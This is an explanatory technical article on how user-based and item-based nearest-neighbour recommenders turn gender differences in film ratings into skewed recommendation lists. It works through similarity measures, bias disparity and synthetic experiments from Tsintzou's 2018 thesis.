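# How item-based and user-based nearest-neighbour recommenders carry rating imbalances between demographic groups into recommendations

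## How nearest-neighbour recommenders work and how group differences are measured

A recommender system picks a short list of items for one person, such as films, books, posts, products or job adverts, from a catalogue too large to browse. Collaborative filtering methods make the pick from the recorded choices of everyone on the service, without any description of the items. Nearest-neighbour recommenders are among the oldest and simplest of these methods, and they come in two kinds. A user-based recommender finds the people whose past choices most resemble a given person's and suggests other items those people chose. An item-based recommender suggests items similar to those the person has already chosen, where two items count as similar if the same people tended to choose both.

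Neither item-based nor user-based recommenders need to know anyone's gender, age or occupation. They work only from people's choices, but those choices differ between groups. The usual example is MovieLens, a film-rating site built by researchers at the University of Minnesota. In *Crank up the volume*, Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019) compared ratings of action and romance films in a sample of 1,259 of the site's heavier users. Action films received 72% of men's ratings in these two genres and 50% of women's. A recommender working from such data may preserve this difference, widen it, narrow it or reverse it.

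How much a group difference in recommendations matters depends on what the system recommends. In the master's thesis *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (University of Ioannina, 2018), Tsintzou contrasts clothes, where a gender difference is expected, with job postings, where it is unwelcome.

### The table of choices and two measures of likeness

Both kinds of recommender work on a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. The entries can be explicit ratings, such as one to five stars, or implicit choices, with a 1 where the person bought, watched or liked the item and a 0 everywhere else. A 0 is only weak evidence of dislike, because the person may never have heard of the item. Real tables are mostly empty. The MovieLens extract that Badrul Sarwar, George Karypis and their colleagues used for an early test of item-based methods had 943 people, 1,682 films and 100,000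 ratings, so about 94% of its cells were empty.

A toy table with five people and five films is enough to follow the arithmetic:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cem | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dora | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Jaccard similarity is the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. Ana and Ben share two of the three films that either of them chose, so their similarity is 2/3. Ana and Cem share one of three (1/3), Ana and Dora share one of four (1/4), and Ana and Eli share none (0). The same calculation works on columns. Films D and E have three viewers between them, and two, Dora and Eli, chose both, so the films' similarity is also 2/3.

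Cosine similarity treats two rows (or two columns) as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. With 0/1 entries, this equals the overlap divided by the square root of the product of the two set sizes, so Ana and Ben score 2/√(2×3), about 0.82. Jaccard and cosine similarity diverge when one set is much bigger than the other. If a film has 4 viewers, all of whom also watched a blockbuster with 100 viewers, the two films have a Jaccard similarity of 4/100, or 0.04, and a cosine similarity of 4/√400, or 0.2.

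With star ratings, the plain cosine similarity between two films can be high even when each viewer liked only one of them. Suppose Fay gives two films 4 and 2 stars, Gus gives them 2 and 4, and each of them averages 3 stars overall. The plain cosine is 16/20, or 0.8. Adjusted cosine, which first subtracts each person's average, gives −1. *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, 2001) compared adjusted cosine with plain cosine and correlation on MovieLens, and adjusted cosine produced the smallest prediction errors. Tsintzou's four methods avoid the problem by using Jaccard similarity on 0/1 choices instead of star ratings.

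### Four ways to score an item

All four methods score every item a person has not yet chosen and recommend the highest-scoring ones. They differ in whether they use the person's neighbours or the item's, and in whether those neighbours must already be linked to the choice, as people who have chosen the item or items the person has chosen. In the formulas, u is the person, i is the item being scored, sim is the similarity, and K is the number of neighbours. S(u, i) is the table entry for that person and item, either 1 or 0.

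**UserKNN.** Find the K people most similar to u. Then:

score(u, i) = [sum of sim(u, n) × S(n, i)] ÷ [sum of sim(u, n)], both sums over those K people n

A film's score is the number of the user's K most similar users who chose it, with each weighted by similarity. With K = 2, Ana's neighbours are Ben (similarity 2/3) and Cem (1/3), and these similarities happen to add up to 1. Film C gets 0.67 from Ben, film D gets 0.33 from Cem, and film E gets nothing because neither neighbour has seen it.

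**The selected-only variant of UserKNN.** Look only among the people who chose item i, take the K of them most similar to u, and add up:

score(u, i) = sum of sim(u, n), over the K most similar people n who chose i

Here a film's score depends on how close the people who chose it are to Ana. Only Ben chose Film C, so it scores 0.67, his closeness to Ana. Three people chose Film D, and the two closest to Ana are Cem (0.33) and Dora (0.25), so it scores their sum, 0.58. Film E scores 0.25 through Dora, who was not close enough to Ana to count in UserKNN.

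**ItemKNN.** Find the K items most similar to i, over the whole catalogue. Then:

score(u, i) = [sum of sim(i, j) × S(u, j)] ÷ [sum of sim(i, j)], both sums over those K items j

The item-based recommender scores each film by the share of its two nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity, that Ana has chosen. Film C's nearest neighbours are A and B, each with a similarity of 1/3. Ana chose both, so C scores 1. D's nearest neighbour is E, at 2/3, which Ana has not seen. A and B tie for second at 1/5. Tsintzou's programs break such ties at random, but the choice doesn't matter here because Ana chose both. D therefore scores 0.2 ÷ 0.87, or 0.23. E's neighbours are D, at 2/3, and B, at 1/4, so E scores 0.25 ÷ 0.92, or 0.27.

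**The selected-only variant of ItemKNN.** Look only among the items u has already chosen, take the K most similar to i, and add up:

score(u, i) = sum of sim(i, j), over the K most similar items j that u chose

An item-based recommender scores an item by how close it is to the things the person has already chosen. Raising K above the number of those things, which for Ana is two, adds nothing.

| Film | UserKNN | UserKNN, selected-only | ItemKNN | ItemKNN, selected-only |
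|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

All four methods rank C first. ItemKNN ranks E second and the other three rank D second, although the data are identical. ItemKNN counts only one of D's two weak links to Ana's films, because E fills the other place in D's neighbourhood.

Tsintzou calls the selected-only variants CUserKNN and CItemKNN, where C stands for context. She expects CUserKNN to separate items more easily than UserKNN, partly because it skips the division, but the division cannot be the reason. UserKNN's denominator depends only on the person, so it is the same for every film Ana might see and cannot change their order. The order changes because the two methods choose different neighbours. In ItemKNN the denominator varies from film to film, so the division does affect the order.

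The formulas also treat popular items differently. When thousands of people chose a film, the selected-only variant of UserKNN draws the K people closest to Ana from a large pool, so the film's sum tends to be high. In ItemKNN, two films with few viewers have a small union, so a handful of shared viewers is enough for a high Jaccard similarity. For that reason, Tsintzou expects rarely chosen items to score better under ItemKNN than under UserKNN. Popularity bias, the tendency to recommend widely chosen items more often than their popularity warrants, is also relevant to group differences, since a large group has more influence on which items are popular.

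### From Usenet to Amazon and Taobao

The user-based method came first. By 1994 Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion groups, carried about 100 megabytes of postings a day, and readers complained that little of it was worth their time. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) let readers score articles from 1 to 5 and used other people's scores to predict how a reader would score an unread article. It gave each of those people a weight between −1 and 1 based on how well their past scores agreed with the reader's, so a low score from somebody with opposite tastes raised the prediction. Readers could use pseudonyms without making the predictions worse. The designers wondered whether readers would split into small groups that saw only what their own members liked.

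By 2003 Amazon had more than 29 million customers and several million products, too many for it to search for similar customers while a shopper waited. Linden, Smith and York (2003), in *Amazon.com Recommendations*, explained that the work of such a search grows with the number of customers and products. Amazon instead computed a table of similar items in advance. When a shopper arrives, the system looks up the items on that shopper's list and merges the results. The time this takes depends on how much the shopper has bought, not on the total number of customers or products.

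A table computed in advance is only useful if it stays accurate for a while, and relations between items change more slowly than relations between people. One day's shopping can change a customer's history a great deal, but it barely affects the relation between two products that thousands of people have bought. Sarwar and colleagues made the same argument in 2001, and in their tests the main gain was speed. On MovieLens ratings with 60 neighbours, the average error was 0.726 stars for the item-based method and 0.732 for the user-based one, which they did not consider a large improvement. Keeping only the most similar items for each film raised the rate from 550 predictions a second to 21,505 on the hardware of the day. Storing just 50 neighbours per film increased the error only slightly, to 0.738.

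In 2004 Deshpande and Karypis, in *Item-Based Top-N Recommendation Algorithms*, used the method to choose a short list from purchase records instead of predicting star ratings. Tsintzou's formulas use the same setting. On eight real datasets, their item-based recommenders were up to a hundred times faster than user-based ones and produced lists of comparable or better quality. They started from the shopper's basket instead of from each candidate item, fetching each basket item's K nearest neighbours and summing the similarities. One rarely bought item in the basket could dominate the total, because two rare items need only a moderate overlap to have a high similarity. Scaling each basket item's similarities to add up to 1 improved the recommendations every time.

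According to Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm*, simply counting how often buyers of one product also bought another would have put Harry Potter books and trash bags at the top of everyone's list. Amazon instead measures how much more likely buyers of one product are to buy the other than the average customer is. It later corrected for heavy buyers, who are more likely to buy almost anything. Details like these determine how much a recommender favours popular items, so two "item-based" systems can behave quite differently.

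Newer methods outperform the nearest-neighbour table in some settings. Engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's film service, trained a neural network on viewing records in date order, and by 2019 it was beating the item-to-item method two to one, measured by whether a customer watched at least one of the top six suggestions within the following two weeks. But the table is still in daily use, mostly as a first stage. *LLM-I2I* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system looks up K similar items for each of the last M items a person interacted with, then passes the resulting M × K candidates to ranking models that choose what the person sees. *PI2I* (2026) reports a 15-day trial of a new item-based method on 5% of the traffic of Taobao, the Chinese shopping site. Taobao was already using several methods, including Swing, which derives the similarity of two items from the interactions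 they share. *Efficient Swing Computation for Retrieval in Large-Scale Recommender Systems* (2026) calls item-to-item retrieval a fundamental paradigm of the field, for much the same reason as in 2001, that the similarities are stable enough to compute offline. Because other models reorder the candidates afterwards, laboratory findings about ItemKNN alone apply only partly to shops that use this arrangement.

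User-based recommendation is rarer at that scale, but the For You feed on the social network Bluesky uses it. *Serving the For You feed*, by the feed's developer, Spacecowboy, describes a program that finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows what else they liked recently. It runs on a gaming PC in the developer's living room. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, put its audience at around 72,000 people in April 2026. The feed's test page, *Bluesky For You feed playground*, offers an optional penalty for generally popular posts.

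### Preference ratio, bias and bias disparity

Seeing what a recommender does to a group requires the same measure of the group's taste before and after recommendation. Tsintzou uses the preference ratio, which is the share of a group's choices that fall in one category. If men made 10,000 choices and 7,000 of them were action films, their preference ratio for action is 0.7. The output preference ratio is the same fraction computed over everything the system recommended to men. Below, p is the input ratio and q is the output ratio.

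A ratio of 0.7 means something different in a catalogue where half the films are action films than in one where a tenth are. So Tsintzou divides the preference ratio by c, the category's share of all items, and calls the result the group's bias for the category. The word carries no blame here. A bias of 1 means that the group chooses from the category as often as random picking would, anything above 1 is a lean towards it, and anything below 1 is a lean away. Bias disparity is then the relative change in bias from the data to the recommendations:

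bias disparity = (output bias − input bias) ÷ input bias

Take a group with 70% action films in its history and 85% in its recommendations. If action films are half the catalogue, the bias goes from 1.4 to 1.7, and the bias disparity is 0.3 ÷ 1.4, or 0.21. If they are only a fifth of the catalogue, the bias goes from 3.5 to 4.25, and the bias disparity is 0.75 ÷ 3.5, which is 0.21 again. The catalogue share always drops out:

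(q/c − p/c) ÷ (p/c) = (q − p) ÷ p

Lin and colleagues define the measure directly in this shorter form. Its minimum is −1, which occurs when a group's recommendations include nothing from a category the group chose.

Because a category's share of recommendations, q, cannot exceed 1, bias disparity cannot exceed 1/p − 1, where p is the group's preference ratio. The maximum is 1.00 for a group that starts at 0.5, 0.43 for one that starts at 0.7, and 0.11 for one that starts at 0.9. If one group's action share rises from 90% to 100% and another's from 50% to 60%, the first group is recommended only action films, yet its bias disparity is 0.11 and the other's is 0.20. The measure can also give very different values for two categories within the same group. If action rises from 70% to 85% and everything else in the catalogue is romance, the romance share falls from 30% to 15%, so the same shift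 gives +0.21 for action and −0.50 for romance. A comparison of men's and women's bias disparities therefore needs to include their preference ratios.

The input and output ratios also weight people differently. The input ratio adds up choices, so someone with 500 ratings counts fifty times as much as someone with 10, while the output ratio counts everyone equally because all recommendation lists are the same length. If one member of a two-person group made 90 choices, 81 of them action films, and the other made 10, one of them an action film, the input ratio is 82 out of 100. If each then gets ten recommendations that match their own history exactly, nine action films for the first and one for the second, the output ratio is 10 out of 20. The bias disparity is −0.39, although neither person's mix has changed. Studies that include only people with many ratings reduce this effect but do not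 eliminate it.

With these measures, four outcomes are possible for a group that leans towards a category. The figures below are for a group whose history is 70% action films, in a catalogue that is 50% action films.

| Outcome | Action share in recommendations | Bias, before → after | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried over unchanged | 70% | 1.4 → 1.4 | 0 |
| Amplified | 85% | 1.4 → 1.7 | +0.21 |
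| Reduced | 60% | 1.4 → 1.2 | −0.14 |
| Reversed | 40% | 1.4 → 0.8 | −0.43 |

An unchanged ratio is the group-level form of calibration, in which recommendations match the mix of categories in a user's history. Bias disparity is negative whether a bias is reduced or reversed. Lin and colleagues describe a negative value as a reversed bias in one passage and a dampened one in another, but only "dampened" follows from the formula. Detecting a reversal requires checking whether the bias has crossed 1, which depends on the category's share of the catalogue. If action films were a fifth of the catalogue, a fall from 70% to 40% would leave the group with a bias of 2, still a strong lean towards action.

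The sign of the bias disparity can also mislead when a group leans away from a category. If the group's bias goes from 0.6 to 0.3, the bias disparity is −0.5, which looks like a reduction, but the group has moved further from an even mix. A lean can also reverse. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018), a short paper with the same title as the thesis, reports a test of UserKNN on MovieLens in which women's bias for romance films went from 1.03 in their ratings to 0.85 in their recommendations. The bias disparity is only −0.17, but a slight lean towards romance became a lean away from it.

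## How group preferences enter the similarities: a worked calculation

An invented film service has 800 men and 200 women as users, and offers 500 action films and 500 romance films. On average, each man chooses 35 action films and 15 romances, and each woman chooses 25 of each. Everyone picks at random within a genre, so the chance that a man has chosen any given action film is 35/500, or 0.07, and the chance that he has chosen any given romance is 0.03. For a woman, both chances are 0.05. The dimensions match those of the simulated data in Tsintzou's thesis.

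The men's preference ratio for action is 0.7 and the women's is 0.5. Action films are half the catalogue, so dividing each ratio by 0.5 gives a bias of 1.4 for the men and 1 for the women. If a recommender then favours action films for the women, that lean comes from the men's ratings.

### Which films look alike

An action film has 66 viewers on average, 56 men and 10 women. A romance film has 34, of whom 24 are men. Even the romance films have mostly male audiences, because there are four times as many men. The average overlaps between two films are:

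| Pair of films | Men who chose both | Women who chose both | Total | Jaccard | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two action films | 3.92 | 0.50 | 4.42 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| An action and a romance film | 1.68 | 0.50 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.046 |
| Two romance films | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 0.018 | 0.036 |

Women add the same half a viewer to every pair of films, so all the differences between the rows come from men. By all three measures, a romance film is closer on average to an action film than to another romance film. Tsintzou noticed the same pattern in a simulation with a single group that strongly preferred one category. Items in the neglected category were more similar to the favoured items than to each other.

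Popularity explains most of the differences between the three totals. If the 66 viewers of an action film and the 34 viewers of a romance film were drawn at random from the 1,000 members, regardless of gender, the totals would be 4.36, 2.24 and 1.16. The real overlap between two romance films is 5.5% above that chance level, and the overlap between an action film and a romance film is 3% below it. The tendency of romance films to share viewers therefore affects the totals much less than the larger audience for action films does.

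### Who counts as a neighbour

Two women have 2.5 films in common on average, 1.25 in each genre. A woman and a man also have 2.5 in common on average, 1.75 action films and 0.75 romances. The total is the same because they share 0.5 more action films and 0.5 fewer romances than two women do. Someone who watches both genres equally has the same average overlap with everyone who has chosen the same number of films, whatever their taste.

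So nothing in the data makes a woman more likely to be matched with other women, and about 80% of her K nearest neighbours are men, as in the membership as a whole. UserKNN then gives an action film an average score of 0.8 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.066, and a romance film 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.034. Although she chose equally from the two genres, the method scores action almost twice as high.

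Tsintzou expected UserKNN to form neighbourhoods of people who favour the same categories. In this example it does so only weakly, and only for men. Two men have 2.9 films in common on average, while a man and a woman have 2.5, so about 87 of a man's 100 nearest neighbours are men. A man's scores are about 0.067 for action and 0.033 for romance, almost the same as a woman's.

Lin and colleagues attributed the pull on women in their MovieLens tests to the larger number of neighbours that a majority supplies. The arithmetic supports this, but group size is only part of the cause. With 500 men and 500 women of the same tastes as before, a woman's scores would still be 0.060 for action and 0.040 for romance, because no group leans towards romance to offset the men.

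When a minority has distinct tastes, its members have more of their own group among their nearest neighbours, but often too few to outweigh the majority's preferences. Suppose the 200 women choose 15 action films and 35 romances each, the reverse of the men's choices. Two women now have 2.9 films in common on average, and a woman and a man have 2.1. About 40 of a woman's 100 nearest neighbours are women, double their share of the membership. The other 60 are men, so action films still score higher for her than romances, at about 0.054 to 0.046, even though 70% of the films she chose are romances.

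### Why raw counts give both methods the same scores

The film side and the person side look like separate routes for the majority's taste, but in the simplest version of the two methods they are the same route. Leave out all normalising, use every person or every film as a neighbour, and let similarity be the plain overlap count. Write S for the table of choices and Sᵀ for the same table with rows and columns swapped. Then S Sᵀ is the table of overlaps between people, Sᵀ S is the table of overlaps between films, and the scores are:

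user-based score(u, i) = sum over people v of (S Sᵀ)(u, v) × S(v, i) = [(S Sᵀ) S](u, i)

item-based score(u, i) = sum over items j of S(u, j) × (Sᵀ S)(j, i) = [S (Sᵀ S)](u, i)

Matrix multiplication gives the same result wherever the brackets go, so the two scores are equal for every person and every item. Both are the sum of S(u, j) × S(v, j) × S(v, i) over all people v and all items j. Including a person's overlap with themselves, or a film's overlap with itself, does not change the scores of films the person has not chosen, because those terms contain S(u, i), which is 0 for such films.

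Each term in the sum is a three-step route from the person to a film they chose, then to someone else who chose it, then to another film that the second person chose. *Network Flow Based Post Processing for Sales Diversity* (2017) describes a recommender that works this way, ranking items by how many three-step random walks from the user end at each. In the toy table of the previous section, Ana can reach film C by two routes, both through Ben, and film D by two routes, one through Cem and one through Dora. Film E has one route, through Dora. Counting by neighbours or by films gives the same totals of 2, 2 and 1. Since C and D have equal counts, the four methods in that section all put C ahead of D because of the scaling and the choice of neighbours.

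For a woman on the invented service, the user-based calculation gives an action film a score of 2.5 × 66 = 165 and a romance film 2.5 × 34 = 85. The item-based calculation gives the same scores, 25 × 4.42 + 25 × 2.18 = 165 and 25 × 2.18 + 25 × 1.22 = 85. The ratio of action to romance is 1.94 to 1. For a man, both calculations give 187.4 and 94.6, a ratio of 1.98 to 1.

These two ratios are nearly the same, although the man's history is 70% action and the woman's is 50%. The woman's equals the ratio of the audiences, 66 to 34. Cañamares and Castells (2017), in *A Probabilistic Reformulation of Memory-Based Collaborative Filtering*, proved a general version of this result. They derived user-based and item-based scoring from probabilities and showed that both become rankings by popularity when people's tastes are independent of one another, so that sharing a choice with somebody reveals nothing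 about which other people are alike. The woman meets this condition exactly, since she overlaps equally with everybody. The man misses it slightly, which moves his ratio from 1.94 to 1.98.

Linear algebra shows how little his taste affects his recommendations. Any mix of the two genres can be split into two patterns: a common one, with action and romance in the ratio 1 to 0.506, and a contrast, with more of one genre and less of the other. The common ratio is almost exactly that of the audiences, 1 to 0.515. Multiplying by the table of average film overlaps stretches the common pattern 48 times as much as the contrast. Men and women differ mainly in the contrast, so the multiplication removes nearly all of the difference between them.

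*How Powerful is Graph Convolution for Recommendation?* (2021) first rescales the table for how active people are and how popular films are, then treats the same product as a low-pass filter. The filter keeps patterns that connected films share and weakens the rest. The paper notes that a neighbourhood method of this type won the Million Song competition, so the product is also a serious recommender in practice. *How Powerful is Graph Filtering for Recommendation* (2024) adds the product as a term to a newer model's scores.

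Models that learn their scores from data show a similar dominant pattern. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) trained three such models on three datasets and extracted the strongest single pattern in the predicted scores. That pattern's cosine similarity with item popularity was consistently above 0.98. In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a model that represents each item as a point in space, and found one direction along which an item's position correlated with its popularity at 0.99. Neither paper studied nearest-neighbour methods or divided people into groups, so they support the mechanism only by analogy.

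### What separates the two methods

User-based and item-based recommendations can differ only if the methods depart from raw counts. *Unifying Nearest Neighbors Collaborative Filtering* (Verstrepen and Goethals, 2014) classifies the possible departures by writing both methods as one weighted sum over pairs of another person and an item. Versions differ in which pairs they include, whose neighbourhoods they use, how they discount popular items or very active people, and how they rescale the result. Each method ignores information that the other uses, and a combined method that used both kinds was more accurate than either.

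These choices change how much the majority's taste affects the woman's recommendations. The table gives the average score for action films divided by the average score for romance films.

| Scoring rule | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Raw overlaps, either method | 1.94 | 1.98 |
| UserKNN, K = 100 | 1.94 | about 2.1 |
| UserKNN, selected-only, K = 10 | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Item cosines summed over the person's films | 1.38 | 1.41 |
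| Item Jaccard similarities summed over the person's films | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| ItemKNN, all films as neighbours, cosine | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| ItemKNN, K = 100, Jaccard | 1.00 | about 1.2 |

UserKNN keeps the full gap because its denominator is the same for every film. The rows that sum item similarities show the selected-only variant of ItemKNN, with K large enough to include the person's whole history. Cosine similarity divides each overlap by the square root of the film's audience size, which removes much of the advantage of having 66 viewers instead of 34. Dividing by the full audience size would remove all of that advantage for the woman, since 165/66 and 85/34 are both 2.5.

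ItemKNN uses a different division, which gives the woman exactly equal scores for action and romance. Its score is a weighted average of the person's own choices among a film's neighbours. She has chosen 5% of the action films and 5% of the romances, so the average is 0.05 whichever films are neighbours, even though the men's ratings still decide which ones are. This protection is less reliable on MovieLens, where ItemKNN moved women's recommendations towards romance in Tsintzou's test and towards action in Lin and colleagues'.

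For the man, the choice of neighbours does matter. With every film as a neighbour, his ratio is only 1.02, well short of his own preference, because an unseen romance film is similar to many action films he has chosen, and these raise its score. Cutting the neighbourhood to K = 100 restores part of the gap. Average overlaps are only one to four viewers, so the nearest 100 films are those whose overlap is well above average by chance. Jaccard similarity also favours films with small audiences. Three shared viewers give two typical romance films a similarity of 3/65, or 0.046, while four shared viewers give a romance film and an action film only 4/96, or 0.042. As a result, only about half of a romance film's 100 nearest neighbours by Jaccard similarity are action films, although the average action film is closer to it than the average romance film. Ranked by raw overlap, more than 80 of the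 100 would be action films. An action film's own neighbourhood is about 77% action.

"Normalised" also covers several formulas. For star ratings, the standard user-based method in *Trust your neighbors* (2021) averages the ratings of only those neighbours who rated the film, so a large audience no longer raises the score by itself. Men's ratings still make up most of the average, because men are 71% of a typical romance film's audience on the invented service and 85% of an action film's. This formula is useless for 0/1 choices, because the average over neighbours who chose a film is always 1. Tsintzou's formulas divide by the similarity of the whole neighbourhood instead.

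The strongest published evidence against the even score comes from Cañamares and Castells, who concluded from a probabilistic derivation that item-based scoring follows popularity with or without normalising. Their formula multiplies the film's own popularity back in, and for the woman it gives action a lead of 1.90 to 1. They also tested the conventional formulas on a million MovieLens ratings, taking every user or item as a neighbour. By their measure of popularity, the average film scored 261. The average film in a top-10 list scored 2,794 under unnormalised user-based scoring, 2,266 under unnormalised item-based scoring and 3 under conventional normalised item-based scoring. The normalised version divided by the similarity of rated neighbours only, so its figure does not carry over directly to ItemKNN, but it does show that the choice of denominator can decide whether popularity drives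 the list. The normalised version was also clearly less accurate than the unnormalised item-based one.

Amazon's correction, which compares buyers of one product with the average customer, gives a similar result. If a film's score is the sum of the ratios of each overlap to the overlap expected by chance, romance scores 2% higher than action for the woman, and action scores 0.5% higher than romance for the man. Each genre now leads for the expected user, but random variation could easily outweigh these margins in a service of 1,000 people.

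### From a score gap to a top-10 list

A woman's UserKNN scores favour action over romance by about 2 to 1, but her list of recommendations is far more lopsided because the recommender sorts the films by score and keeps only the top ones.

With K = 100, a film's score is roughly the number of her 100 neighbours who chose it. Scores average 6.6 for action films and 3.4 for romance films, and individual films vary by chance. A film needs a score of about 12 to make her top 10. About 15 of the 475 action films she has not chosen reach that score, and there is about a 7% chance that at least one of the 475 romance films she has not chosen does. Her list is therefore more than 99% action, and so is a man's. Her bias disparity is almost +1.00 and his is +0.43, the maximum for each.

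The effect of the score gap depends on its size relative to the random variation between films. With no variation, every action film would have the same score and every romance film a slightly lower one, so even a 1% gap would fill the list with action films. With K = 10 there is much more variation. An action film averages 0.66 neighbours and a romance film 0.34, but films get into the list with three or four, and about 14% of the places go to romance films. More neighbours reduce the relative variation, so the list favours action films more strongly, which fits what Tsintzou found when she raised K. The selected-only variant of UserKNN can amplify strongly with a ratio of only 1.2 for the same reason, because it adds up the similarities of each film's ten closest viewers, and those sums vary less from film to film than UserKNN's counts do.

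Longer lists are less skewed. Her top 200 under UserKNN with K = 100 would be about 92% action, and the pool of all films with a score above zero is almost evenly split. Tsintzou also found that the candidate pool was less skewed than the lists, and took this as a sign that scoring by similarity increases bias and that re-ranking could reduce it. In the worked example, most of the skew comes from cutting the pool down to a list, because nearly all the romance films are in the pool but rank just below the cutoff.

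On average, ItemKNN gives a woman a list split evenly between the two genres, because both have the same average score and similar variation. With K = 100, a man's list is roughly 80% action, up from 70% in his history. The same 1,000 people, with the same choices, would therefore get almost identical lists from UserKNN but clearly different ones from ItemKNN.

### What the example leaves out

Real groups are not uniform, and assuming that they are affects the women's results most. Suppose that half of the 200 women choose 40 romances and 10 action films and the other half do the reverse. The group's preference ratio is still 0.5, but a romance-loving woman now has 3.4 films in common with others like her and 1.9 with a man. About 34 of her 100 nearest neighbours are other romance lovers, who make up only a tenth of the membership, and her UserKNN ratio falls from 1.94 to about 1.15. She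 is still pushed slightly towards action, although 80% of her choices are romances. The group average hides this because it can be balanced when no member's preferences are. Theoretical work on when each method performs well has concentrated on this kind of structure. *Regret Bounds and Regimes of Optimality for User-User and Item-Item Collaborative Filtering* (2017) proved that user-based filtering comes close to the best possible performance when people fall into types and items have no structure, and that item-based filtering does so in the opposite case. It measures performance by the total number of poor recommendations, so its results don't show whether a small type gets more than its share of them.

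Adding sub-genres would also improve the women's recommendations. The example assumes that users choose films at random within a genre, so women and men draw their action films from the same pool. If women preferred spy films and men preferred war films, the overlaps in viewers would make spy films similar to one another, and a woman's action recommendations would at least come from the part of the genre she prefers. The film-side similarities would then reflect preferences within a genre, which the two-genre table leaves out.

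Heavy raters from the majority have the opposite effect. In the raw product, a person's influence grows with the square of their number of choices. Someone with 500 choices overlaps ten times as much with everybody as someone with 50 and also adds ten times as many films to the count, so one man with 500 choices carries as much weight as 100 men with 50 each. Cosine similarity between people reduces this effect without removing it. Verstrepen and Goethals discount such people further, arguing that someone who likes many things gives weak evidence about any one taste.

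## Experiments on synthetic ratings

Real ratings mix several causes. On MovieLens, men outnumber women, some people rate far more films than others, and every genre has sub-genres that appeal to different people. With synthetic data, an experimenter can control these factors and change one at a time. Tsintzou did this for all four nearest-neighbour methods in the 2018 thesis, and the short paper with Pitoura and Tsaparas applies the same design to UserKNN alone.

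Each dataset has 1,000 users and 1,000 items, and the items fall into two categories. Each user chooses about 50 items, or 5% of the catalogue, at random within each category. Tsintzou sets each group's preference ratio for its favoured category and raises it from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.05. Every user gets 10 recommendations, and each result is the average of 10 runs. K ranges from 10 to 200 for UserKNN and ItemKNN, and from 10 to 50 for the selected-only variants.

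Tsintzou presents the results as curves and describes where they rise, fall and level off. The neighbour counts and list percentages below for particular cases are expected values calculated from the design's probabilities, not measurements from the thesis. They assume K = 100 unless stated otherwise, and they explain why the curves bend where they do.

### One group with one taste

If all 1,000 users favour the same category to the same degree, a user's nearest neighbours resemble that user only by chance, and UserKNN comes close to ranking items by popularity. At a preference ratio of 0.6, about 6 of a user's 100 neighbours have chosen a typical item in the favoured category, compared with about 4 for a typical item in the other. Because only the top ten items are recommended, this gap is enough to fill roughly 96% of the list with items from the favoured category. Similarly, in Tsintzou's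 experiments, recommendations with large K were completely one-sided at ratios of 0.6 and above, and smaller K amplified the preference less.

With large K, the selected-only variant of UserKNN gave almost completely one-sided lists even at 0.55, the smallest lean in the experiment. At that ratio a favoured item has about 55 viewers and any other item about 45, so a sum over an item's 50 closest viewers is close to a count of all its viewers. With the selected-only variant of ItemKNN, one-sidedness rose less steeply at small leans and depended less on K, but it also peaked at around 0.6.

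ItemKNN reduced the lean towards the favoured category at ratios up to about 0.65 and amplified it above that. It had the smallest bias disparity of the four methods, but at a ratio of 0.95 with large K, the favoured category's share of recommendations dropped sharply. Tsintzou attributes this to the neglected items taking most of their neighbours from the favoured category. At 0.95, a neglected item shares on average 0.475 viewers with each favoured item and only 0.025 with each other neglected item. Its score therefore draws on items that users chose often and can be high enough for it to be recommended. At a ratio of exactly 1, nobody chooses the neglected items, so they have no similarity to any other item and are not recommended.

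### Two equal groups with opposite tastes

In the next experiment, 500 users favoured one category and 500 favoured the other, equally strongly. Up to a ratio of 0.6, all four methods preserved the users' preference or reduced it slightly. Above 0.6, they quickly began to amplify it. UserKNN and ItemKNN recommended only the favoured category from about 0.8, and the selected-only variants from about 0.75.

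The change is sudden because the overlap between two users depends on the square of d, the distance of the preference ratio from 0.5. Two members of the same group share 2.5 + 10d² items on average, and two members of different groups share 2.5 − 10d², so doubling d quadruples the difference. The table shows the effect on UserKNN.

| Preference ratio | Items shared with own group | Items shared with other group | Own-group members among 100 nearest | Favoured category's share of the top 10 |
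|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 56 | about 58% |
| 0.7 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 74 | about 95% |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 93 | almost 100% |

At 0.6 the neighbourhood is a nearly even mix of the two groups, so their opposite tastes nearly cancel. At 0.8 almost everyone in the neighbourhood leans the same way as the user.

UserKNN and ItemKNN produced almost identical curves here because the synthetic ratings are symmetric. With equal groups, equal categories and mirrored tastes, swapping the rows and columns of the ratings table gives a table with the same statistical make-up, and ItemKNN on one table performs the same calculation as UserKNN on the other. The resemblance disappears once the groups or the categories no longer mirror each other, so these curves are weak evidence of how the two methods behave on other data.

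### More neighbours, longer lists and the candidate pool

Raising K increased the skew in most of these experiments, even though the added neighbours are less similar. At a ratio of 0.7, about 84% of a user's 10 nearest neighbours belong to the user's own group, compared with 74% of the nearest 100. Yet favoured items make up about 80% of the top 10 with K = 10 and about 95% with K = 100. As in the worked calculation, a larger neighbourhood reduces the effect of chance, and here that outweighs the loss of similarity.

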